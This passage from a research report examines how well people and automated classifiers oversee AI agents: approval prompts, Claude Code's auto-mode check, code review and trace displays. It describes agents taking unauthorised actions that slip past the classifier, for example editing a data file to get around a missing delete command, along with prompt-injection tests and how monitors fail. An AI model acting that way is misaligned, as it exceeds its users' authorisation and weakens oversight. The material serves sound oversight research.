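A pipeline can also send doubtful cases to other models before sending them to a person. *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) describes a healthcare system modelled on how nurses, doctors and specialists share work. Up to three agents assess a case in the first tier, two in the second and one in the third. Each agent gives a risk level, a confidence score, its reasoning and a recommendation on whether to escalate. If any agent recommends escalation, the system proposes the case to the next tier, which can refuse it and return it with comments. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the system scored 62.0% on a medical triage benchmark, compared with 57.1% for the best alternatives.

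The system worked best with the strongest models in the first tier, which was nearly as safe as using them everywhere. Putting the weakest models first was less safe. Removing the first-tier agents also did the most harm, which makes sense because a danger that the first tier overlooks may never reach the others. Jung and colleagues, by contrast, put their cheapest model first and still met their target, probably because they calibrated each model's threshold on labelled cases, whereas the healthcare agents relied on their own judgment about when to escalate.

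Requests for human oversight were associated with higher confidence. Most requests made with more than 90% confidence were for cases the agent had rated as high or critical risk. The high confidence applied to the judgment that the case was dangerous, so a rule that escalated only low-confidence cases would have kept many of these cases from reaching a doctor.

Kim and colleagues also had six doctors assess the system on 20 triage cases. The doctors agreed moderately well on whether a case needed human oversight, but hardly at all on whether the system's recommendation was appropriate. Adding their feedback raised accuracy from 40% to 60% without making any correct answers wrong. That is a catch rate of one third, so most errors may remain even when experts review the cases that need oversight.

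### Ordering the review queue

If the operator's time is fixed, it may be better to rank cases than to set a threshold. The operator starts with the most doubtful and stops when time runs out. *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two datasets that pair English sentences with translations into formal logic. Two reviewers checked 275 items from FOLIO and 100 from MALLS by hand and found that about 42% of the translations in each were wrong.

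A model then judged each translation as correct, incorrect or uncertain, and proposed a replacement unless it judged the original correct. The resulting translations were right 93% of the time after a "correct" verdict, 51% after "incorrect" and 28% after "uncertain", averaged over three models and three datasets, one of which was already almost free of errors. The queue therefore began with replies that software could not read, followed by uncertain, incorrect and correct items, in increasing order of reliability.

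With Gemma 4, the best of the three models, a reviewer would need to check about 20% of FOLIO and 5% of MALLS to bring each dataset to 90% accuracy. Checking the original items in random order would take 76%. Some of the reduction came from the model's rewriting rather than the order of checking. When a model translated everything from scratch and the reviewer checked the results in random order, reaching 90% accuracy required checking 61% of FOLIO and 29% of MALLS.

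These figures assume a reviewer who fixes every error they are shown and never introduces one. On the original FOLIO items, a reviewer who catches 60% of errors would reach only 83% accuracy after checking every item. Even the two expert reviewers initially disagreed about whether the translation was correct on 9.1% of FOLIO items. The model's "correct" verdicts covered around half of the data and were more than 97% accurate, so a reviewer who skipped them would miss a small number of errors.

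### False alarms when errors are rare

FOLIO was unusually easy to prioritise because so many of its items were wrong. When errors are rare, even a fairly accurate checker produces mostly false alarms. Liu (2026), in *The More the Better?*, measured this with 300 synthetic credit memos, each checked against six requirements. Of the resulting 1,800 items, 37% had a defect.

The weakest model, Qwen3.5 9B, flagged 61% of the defects and 16% of the correct items when it worked alone. At the study's defect rate, 69% of its flags would be true. If only 2% of items had defects, the model would flag about 12 of the 20 defective items in every 1,000. It would also flag about 157 of the 980 correct items, so only 7% of its flags would be true. A test set with many errors can therefore make a checker look much more useful than it will be in practice.

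Review can be worthwhile even when most flags are false. A 7% chance of error is still above the 5.8% threshold for the reviewer who catches 60% of errors and spoils 2% of correct outputs. This assumes the reviewer remains as careful when 13 of 14 flags are false.

A designer should check what the false alarms have in common before adding reviewers. More than half of this model's false alarms came from one requirement, which concerned the ratio of a customer's credit limit to their monthly income. The model treated figures rounded to one decimal place as errors. Clarifying that requirement might remove much of the review work.

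Liu also ran each model three times on every memo and compared two rules: flag an item if any run produced an objection, or flag it only if a majority did. The next table applies the measured rates to 1,000 items, 20 of them defective.

| Model | Majority: defects flagged | Majority: false alarms | Any vote: defects flagged | Any vote: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | 12 | 137 | 17 | 344 |
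| Qwen3.5 27B | 17 | 47 | 19 | 171 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 3 | 19 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

Sending a case to the operator when any one vote flags it catches more defects but also raises more false alarms. For each extra defect caught, Haiku raises about 15 more false alarms, the smaller Qwen model 39 and the larger one 53. With Sonnet, the voting rule makes little difference. The votes come from repeated runs of one model, so votes from different models might give a different balance between defects caught and false alarms.

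The cost rule can determine which cases to send to the operator. If an error costs $500, a review costs $8 and the operator catches 60% of defects, sending one more defect for review saves $292 on average, enough to pay for about 36 false alarms. Flagging on any vote is then worthwhile with Haiku but not with either Qwen model. If the operator also spoils 2% of correct items, each false alarm costs $18, so the saving covers only 16 of them, and flagging on any vote barely breaks even with Haiku.

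## Whether people stop harmful actions at approval prompts

The escalation examples so far assumed an operator who catches 60% of the errors they see, but the catch rate at approval prompts may be much lower. Most of the evidence comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic. By default, it originally asked users before running commands or changing files. In August 2026 Anthropic began replacing most of these prompts with an automated check called auto mode, and published a large experiment in support of the change.

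### Anthropic's experiment

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked in a test environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

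The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. Stopping every command that either the testers or auto mode objected to would have raised the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers added so little because they approved almost everything. A tendency to make the same errors as auto mode explains little of this, since the correlation between their errors was only about 0.09.

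Testers also refused fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. They refused about 17% of those that appeared early, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The usual explanation is approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to prompts after seeing many of them. Part of the decline could instead reflect which testers reached the later prompts, because those who click quickly see more prompts and Anthropic does not state whether it placed the dangerous command at random. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts would not be enough to make the prompts reliable.

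### What the experiment leaves open

The gap between testers and auto mode is far too large to be due to chance, but the catch rates may not apply in other settings. The testers had nothing of their own at risk. A developer who sees a command that would affect their own production database has more reason to stop and a better chance of recognising the danger. But people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual. People's catch rate in real use could therefore be higher or lower than 13.6%.

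Planting one dangerous command in every session shows how often people stop such a command, but not how often agents propose one. A planted command may also be unusually easy for an automated check to recognise if it has little to do with the work in progress, since real mistakes often look like sensible steps towards the user's goal that go slightly too far.

The published results also lack a false correction rate, the share of safe commands that the check would have blocked. A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without that rate. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. Its involvement makes miscounting less likely, but it doesn't rule out a test that happens to suit auto mode.

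The testers saw ordinary approval prompts in a routine stream, so the result is good evidence against relying on people to catch harmful actions that way. It is much weaker evidence about whether a person would catch them when reviewing a few important actions with time to investigate.

### How people treat prompts in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Habitual clicking is the more likely explanation, given the low catch rate in the experiment. The approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of commands deserved refusal.

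Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they engage with plans. The survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues also suggests this, since developers stepped in more often over misunderstood tasks and wrong approaches than over risky commands. The rejection rate doesn't show that users are 13 times better at spotting danger in a plan, because they may reject a harmless plan that isn't what they want.

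Many users avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Five percent of users allowed every shell command, and another 43% had rules that Anthropic considers nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A firm that relies on approval prompts should check whether its staff still see them.

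Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm, meaning damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, occurred without an explicit request from the user in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

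Selection could distort this comparison in several ways. The percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how readily the software flags sessions in each mode. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions in each mode, and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions. There would be 63 seriously harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, despite auto mode's lower percentage. Users also choose their own mode, and those working on production systems may prefer manual approval, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. On the other hand, if auto mode sessions are longer, each has more chances to go wrong, and the percentages would understate auto mode's advantage. The comparison is encouraging for auto mode, but it can't establish that the mode caused the difference.

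### How the automated check decides

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, actions that only read files go ahead without a check. Edits to files inside the project do too, because the user can review and reverse them later. A model called a classifier checks almost every other action, including shell commands and web requests, and either allows or blocks it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

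The classifier's fast first stage blocks anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reconsiders only what the first one blocked. On 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff, the second stage cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system goes back to asking the user.

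This early version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as authorised by the user. For example, asking an agent to clean up a proposed code change doesn't authorise it to overwrite the project's history.

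A rough calculation shows why a developer might still prefer the automated check. Suppose agents propose 10,000 actions, ten of them harmful. A person who spends five seconds on each prompt works for 14 hours and, at the testers' catch rate, stops one or two of the harmful actions. An automated check with an 89% catch rate stops about nine. At a 0.4% false block rate, it also blocks about 40 harmless actions, most of which need only a retry. These rates come from different tests, so the comparison is only indicative. Prompts show the operator nearly every harmful action, though the operator usually misses it, while auto mode never shows the operator the harmful actions that its check allows.

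### Outside tests of the check

Auto mode does much worse when the limits of a request are vague. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and ETH Zurich, gave Claude Code 128 such requests. In one, the user asked it to cancel their old computing jobs, but other people's jobs had similar names. Across all the requests, the agent attempted 253 actions that would change something, of which 142 went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, or 81%.

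Part of the problem was that the classifier didn't check 51 of the 115, because they were edits to project files. For instance, when the agent couldn't find the command for deleting stored data, it edited the file that listed the data instead. But of the actions the classifier did check, it still allowed 64 of the 91 unauthorised ones (70%) and blocked 22 of the 69 legitimate ones (32%).

Ji and colleagues caution against comparing 81% with Anthropic's 17%, because they designed their requests to be hard. They didn't test human reviewers on the same actions, so the study doesn't show that approval prompts would have done better. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Anthropic's description of the early version, the classifier did too. The two may therefore have misread the vague requests in the same way, though Ji and colleagues didn't test this.

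Anthropic has changed the check since then. The classifier now receives information on whether a code repository is public or private, and whether a command would discard unsaved work. It is designed never to approve a category of actions that includes sending confidential data outside the organisation. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, attacked the check before and after some of these changes, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The second round included some attacks that Anthropic had never seen.

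Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of the three Claude models tested in auto mode. This is limited evidence that the check works, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without any check.

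Commenting on these results in a post also titled *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) agreed that the check is better than constant prompts but wanted more independent confirmation. His example of what might get through was a routine-looking instruction to run a software package before testing some code, where the package steals data.

Two months later, *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar weakness using 102 tasks in which a user asks for something harmless but the tool that does it also deletes or overwrites a protected file. These tasks ended in harm 62.7% of the time with auto mode and 71.6% with no approval step. On a more varied set of 682 tasks, the figures were 14.8% and 19.7%. The results may not match what Claude Code users experience, because the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI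 model instead of Anthropic's own and ran the agents with no approval step in different surrounding software.

The same paper suggests a remedy, a system called Caper that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace and records its effects. A model then judges those effects against the user's request, and Caper undoes the command if the model rejects them. When Caper replaced the built-in classifier in Claude Code, with the same models and tasks, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden-harm tasks and from 14.8% to 10.0% on the others.

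This finding matters for human approval too, because even a careful person can't always tell from a command what it will delete. A command to clean up and rebuild a program may delete temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a script that the prompt doesn't show. Some apparent inattention at prompts may therefore be due to missing information, although the commands in Anthropic's experiment were supposed to be clearly dangerous.

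### Whether other kinds of supervision work better

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four ways of supervising agents that operate a computer for the user, with 48 participants in a live web environment. The strategy had a more reliable effect on how often participants encountered a problematic action than on whether they could correct one once it was visible. Plan-based strategies were associated with fewer problematic actions, but not with an equally strong improvement in stopping those that still occurred.

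With 48 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement in correction. Its interviews and observations offer a plausible reason why correction is hard. Participants had a button to stop the agent, but they also had to recognise when a step needed their judgment, and a risky step often looks like the safe ones around it.

Adding the agent's reasoning to the approval prompt may not help people recognise a harmful action. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped such reasoning or gave up on it because it took too long or there was too much of it.

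### Which prompts to keep

Anthropic holds that automated checks should replace most prompts. Gomes and McPeak take the same view, and introduced a similar feature for the coding tool Cursor on the grounds that people stop reading repeated requests. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for this position. If the reviewer tires, sending them more cases can make the whole system less safe, because each extra case reduces the attention left for the others. An attacker could exploit this by flooding the reviewer with requests.

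Others want to keep human review for actions that are hard to undo or have serious consequences. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding in advance how much oversight to apply to money transfers, deletions, passwords, permission changes and messages to outsiders, with a preview or explicit approval for high-impact actions. Some of Anthropic's customers already work this way, according to *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a marketing article for the company. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production systems and checks each action by hand. A manager at Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages to other people.

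A third proposal is to redesign the prompts so that people can make a real decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole. This suits work that the operator can still reverse, but a payment has to wait for approval. Caper's trial runs have the same limit, because undoing a command inside an isolated copy can't recover money or an email already sent from it.

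These proposals fit together well because an automated check can handle routine, reversible actions, leaving the operator a small number of prompts that deserve proper attention. Their weakness is that they rely on people doing much better when prompts are rare. The testers' 17% catch rate early in a session suggests that rarity alone won't achieve this, and none of these studies measured how often people catch harmful actions when they review only high-stakes actions with the evidence in front of them.

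Anthropic still advises users to review Claude's actions themselves, rather than rely on auto mode, for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Organisations can enforce this with rules that forbid an action or require a prompt for it, which take effect before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. Willison prefers to go further and keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm, which protects the firm even when both the classifier and the human reviewer fail.

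For the scaffolding firm, that could mean an agent that prepares payments but has no access to suppliers' bank details. If a supplier's account needs changing, the prompt should show the old and new account numbers and the message that requested the change. The operator should phone the supplier, using the number already in the firm's records, before approving the change.

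## Whether people find errors in finished work

Someone who reviews finished work can see the whole result, try it out and take their time, which a person answering an approval prompt often can't. But finished work usually looks right, and when a defect gives no warning, the reviewer has to suspect a problem before they can find it.

### An experiment with silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people find errors in finished work. Its 36 participants, aged 19 to 35, each had an AI agent write six short Python functions for jobs such as billing and timetabling. Two were correct, two had a silent defect, and two had a blatant defect that made the supplied checks fail. Each function had to pass these checks before participants could hand it in, but they were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. They could read and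 edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). The 72nd task produced no usable result. The catch rate depended heavily on the defect. When a billing function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, participants caught the defect 75% of the time. When a timetable function wrongly merged back-to-back classes, they caught it only 8% of the time. An average catch rate is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers will catch a particular kind of error.

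Beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

### Where the checking failed

Participants did some checking beyond what the experiment required in 65 of the 71 tasks, so carelessness doesn't explain most of the misses. The table shows how far their checking went in the 43 tasks where the defect remained.

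| What the participant did | Missed defects |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Made only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 misses, the participant never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect. When participants did produce such evidence, they fixed 26 of 35 defects (74%). The main obstacle was therefore choosing the right thing to check.

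Testing the billing function with a charge followed by an equal refund reveals the problem, because the total should be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it. Similarly, the scaffolding firm that receives one bill under two invoice numbers would find the duplicate by searching its payment history for the same hire period, rather than by a generic check such as adding up the invoice again.

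Some participants asked the agent to check its own code or to write tests, which they then ran. This can work, but only if the person knows what the tests do and don't cover.

### Why confidence is a poor guide

Participants who missed a defect were usually sure of their work. In 34 of the 43 misses (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect. A firm that asks reviewers for a confidence score at sign-off would learn little from it about which cases to check again.

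Asking participants how thoroughly they had checked was more useful. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking almost a point more thorough for the one they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's other ratings, because people used the scale differently.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. The longer time includes fixing the defect, and a person who has noticed something odd has a reason to stay, so the difference doesn't show that participants would have caught the rest with five more minutes. The billing task had the highest catch rate and the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes, while participants spent 8.7 minutes on the timetable task and nearly always missed the defect.

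### Whether feedback and visible failures help

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They then caught 51% of silent defects, up from 28%. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but more of those checks addressed a relevant risk, and they interpreted the evidence better. Practice may account for some of the improvement, since there was no comparison group without feedback. Even so, showing reviewers what they missed takes little effort and seems promising.

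A visible failure may also make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came immediately after a blatant one, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when a correct task came in between. This would fit Bainbridge's concern about monitoring reliable machines, because a single success might restore trust.

The groups are too small to rely on. The 24 tasks came from 12 people and the 11 tasks from six, so a few weaker programmers in the second group could have produced much of the gap. If the order made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about once in 20 experiments. Overall, participants caught about 40% of silent defects whether or not they had already seen a blatant one in that round. The result justifies a larger experiment, but it is weak evidence for planting visible errors to keep reviewers alert.

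The catch rates may not carry over to professional work either. The researchers planted the defects, the functions were short, and one participant admitted to trying less hard because the tasks felt unimportant. Professional reviewers have more at stake, but they also have more changes to review, and larger ones.

### Experiments in other fields

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

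Combinations of people and AI tended to lose performance on tasks that required a decision, such as a diagnosis, and to do better on tasks that required creating something. The finding about creative tasks is less certain because only about a tenth of the results came from them. Combinations also gained performance when people were better than the AI, and lost performance when the AI was better.

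Accepting or rejecting finished work is a decision, so these losses are relevant to reviewers. A reviewer who accepted everything would do as well as the AI alone, so when a human-AI combination does worse, people must be changing some right answers to wrong ones. As models improve, a firm therefore has to watch the false correction rate as closely as the catch rate. However, many of the experiments used older and simpler systems, and the experiments don't show how a pipeline would perform if it sent people only selected cases.

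Expertise offers limited protection against bad advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
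|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Even the most experienced group was right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. Some images may have been harder than others, so the suggestions may not explain the whole gap. But the gap was much smaller for the experts, which suggests that they relied more on their own reading of the image.

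### Why review worked in the Swedish trial

A trial in Sweden shows that people and AI can do better together in the same field. Researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women attending breast screening to two groups. In the standard group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, software first scored each mammogram for risk from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on higher-risk images. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored up to 9, and two read each one that scored 10.

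Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported the trial's full results in *The Lancet*. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without AI, and raised no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial had shown that AI support cut the number of readings by 44%.

The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it can't show which part was responsible for the result. Several features probably helped. A radiologist still read every examination, so none went unread because of a low risk score. The software directed the second reading to the images most likely to need it, and it marked places in the original image that the radiologist could inspect directly. By contrast, a code reviewer often starts from an agent's finished solution and a set of passed tests, neither of which shows where to look for errors.

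Specialists made the decisions, and they practise the task every day. An operator who reviews unfamiliar work once a week would have less to contribute.

The 80.5% figure is the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next screening. Finding slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm therefore also raises it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but that difference could be due to chance. The evidence that the arrangement saved work without missing more cancers is therefore stronger than the evidence that it prevented harm.

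### How often people review agents' code

For code, the largest body of field data comes from GitHub, a site where developers share and review software. A developer or agent submits a pull request, a proposed change that others can inspect before someone merges it into the project. These records show who reviewed a change, but not what share of defects reviewers caught, because that would require knowing about the defects nobody found.

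Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents and found no recorded review for 61% of them. Of those with a review, 59% had only AI reviewers. People helped review about 16% of all the pull requests.

The choice of projects explains much of this apparent neglect of agents' work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, a person reviewed about 30% of the agents' changes and 31% of the human ones. However, 26% of the comments people wrote on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, such as a request to fix something, compared with 2% on human changes.

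The trend over time is unclear. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent changes with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human changes. But in 40% of agent pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had requested it. The comparable figure for human changes was 21.5%. Whether human oversight looks better or worse for agents' code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer.

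Review may also have become less thorough. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks open-source projects in AI research. By June 2026, people were writing 36% as many comments per line on AI-assisted changes as they had on changes in early 2024. For changes without AI, the figure was 46%, so the decline isn't limited to AI-assisted work. Fewer comments could mean less careful review or just fewer complaints about style.

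### What gets past review

Later repairs reveal some of the errors that reviewers missed or never saw. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests from the first half of 2025 for 30 days, looking for later changes that fixed a problem the original had introduced. Human annotators and a language model confirmed the links. They found such a fix for 3.7% of agents' changes and 2.3% of human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents. These rates are minimums, because a defect counts only if someone noticed and repaired it within the 30 days.

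Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, followed individual lines of code in 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. Developers and agents changed or removed agent-written and human-written lines at similar overall rates, but they made corrective changes to agent-written lines 49% more often. After 180 days, bug fixes had altered 4.0% of agent-written lines and 2.7% of human-written lines.

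Agents' code also needed more maintenance, relative to human code, in projects that merged more changes without review. This relative maintenance was about 6% higher for each 10-percentage-point increase in the unreviewed share. This is the strongest field evidence that review works, but it is still weak. The link was barely statistically significant, and the maintenance measure counted every later change to the code, not just bug fixes. Projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too, such as having less time for testing.

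### The case for ending mandatory review

If people miss most silent defects and skip many reviews, a firm might reasonably ask whether to keep requiring reviews. Monperrus (2026) argues in *The End of Code Review* that it should not. Monperrus claims that agents can now serve every purpose of code review at lower cost, including finding defects, enforcing style, explaining changes to colleagues and keeping a team informed. Monperrus also considers it a dead end to have agents write code that people must approve, because agents produce plausible code faster than anyone can examine it. Reviewers then approve whatever looks right and passes its tests, which gives a false sense of safety.

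The third part of the argument is about the time human review takes. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their time on review, and changes wait hours or days for it. As agents catch more defects, fewer remain for people to find, but human review takes just as long. Monperrus believes that for routine changes the time and delay already outweigh the benefit.

The proposal is narrower than its title suggests. People would still have to approve high-risk changes, new architectural choices and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable. They would also step in when an agent reported uncertainty. An independent agent would review the code in all other cases.

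Monperrus offers no new data, and some of the evidence concerns how often agents solve programming problems, which doesn't show how often they notice errors in a plausible solution. Monperrus accepts that agents can approve defective code and recommends having several agents review a change and requiring them to agree. But neither this rule nor calling in a person when agents are uncertain would expose a mistake that all the agents share and are confident about.

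In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants nearly always tried to check the code, and when they missed a defect, it was usually because they had chosen the wrong checks. The worry about rubber-stamping is well founded at approval prompts, but it doesn't describe this behavior. These reviewers needed better direction, and ending human review would solve the problem only if agents could find the same defects.

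### Whether agents can replace the reviewer

Agents still miss many defects of this kind. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 agent-written changes to Django, a tool for building websites. All 90 had passed a benchmark's tests, but the researchers classed 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests. The models could run the code and write their own tests. Even at the high effort setting, Opus accepted 45% of the wrong changes, Sonnet 49% and Haiku 51%. At low effort, they accepted 65% to 78%.

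The models rarely rejected correct changes, doing so in 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%. Their misses may also look worse than they were, because for 32 of the 55 wrong changes, the stricter test may have checked for something the original request didn't include. No people reviewed the same changes, so the study can't show whether a person would have done better.

*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) allows a rough comparison on a larger benchmark of 1,000 real bugs from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the change was merged, and the other half were found only later. The researchers gave agents the original changes to review without saying that they contained a bug. The best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, named 71.9% of the bugs among its top five comments. It found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had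 caught and 64.2% of those the reviewers had missed.

Together, the agent and the human reviewers found 82.1% of the bugs. The agent alone missed about 28 in every 100 and the combination missed about 18, so the people caught more than a third of what the agent missed. This supports the reply to Monperrus that people and agents catch different errors. Human reviewers did relatively better on problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents did better on severe bugs and reliability problems.

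The size of the human contribution is uncertain because the researchers chose the even split between caught and missed bugs. If reviewers had caught only 20 of every 100 bugs, and the agent's success rates within each group had stayed the same, people would have caught about four bugs that the agent missed instead of ten. The 82.1% figure also depends on reviewers staying as alert when an agent reviews alongside them, and on someone acting on the agent's correct comments. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI-written reviews led expert developers to find more minor problems but no more serious ones.

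Agents did worse when a bug was not visible in the change itself. Their performance fell by up to 25.5% on two large private company codebases, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports a similar result from a very small test. Claude found all five textbook programming mistakes, but detection ranged from 0% to 100% when the code broke a convention of its field, such as the correct way to calculate an insurance premium for part of a year. A business pipeline depends on many such conventions, and staff may know some of them without having written them down.

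### Where people still add the most

The gap was widest for the written instructions that tell agents how to behave in a project. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) asked three coding agents to review changes to these files about which people had raised 1,912 concerns. Each agent raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and together they raised 6.9%. People often pointed out that something was missing, untrue or unnecessary, whereas AI reviewers in ordinary use commented more on formatting and consistency.

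The test favours people, because it counts only concerns that people raised and gives agents no credit for anything else they found. The models were not the strongest available, and one agent often dismissed a change with a single sentence. But many of the missed concerns mattered to the projects. Where the outcome was known, the author of the change had acted on 71% of the concerns that all three agents missed.

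For the scaffolding firm, the equivalent is the file that records how to apply the €8,000 limit and how to handle discounts. No test can show that a rule is missing or that the firm no longer wants an existing one. If the firm has to cut back on human review, it should stop reviewing routine invoices before it stops reviewing changes to that file.

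## Preparing a case for review and making the correction

Dissanayake and colleagues found that many reviewers miss errors because they check the wrong things. Good case preparation can direct the operator to the right check, but if it is done badly, it can give them new reasons to trust a wrong answer.

### What the operator should see first

Many systems show the operator an agent's step-by-step trace. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) describe three Microsoft Research studies of these traces, each with 12 participants. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for its user.

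In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs and could read a trace of every step, with summaries and screenshots. Together, they and the agent got 16 of 31 completed attempts wrong. One job was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. In six of the 12 attempts at this job, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them reached the right answer. Participants found the trace long and repetitive, and several checked it only if the final answer looked odd.

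The second study compared three shorter displays of finished work.

| Design | What it shows | Accuracy on wrong answers | Accuracy on right answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | The agent's steps as a diagram | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | A written justification linked to screenshots | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | Requirements for the answer and assumptions the agent made | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

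Each design had its own three tasks, which may account for some of the difference. But participants' explanations support the ranking. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable, and a flowchart shows little besides the process.

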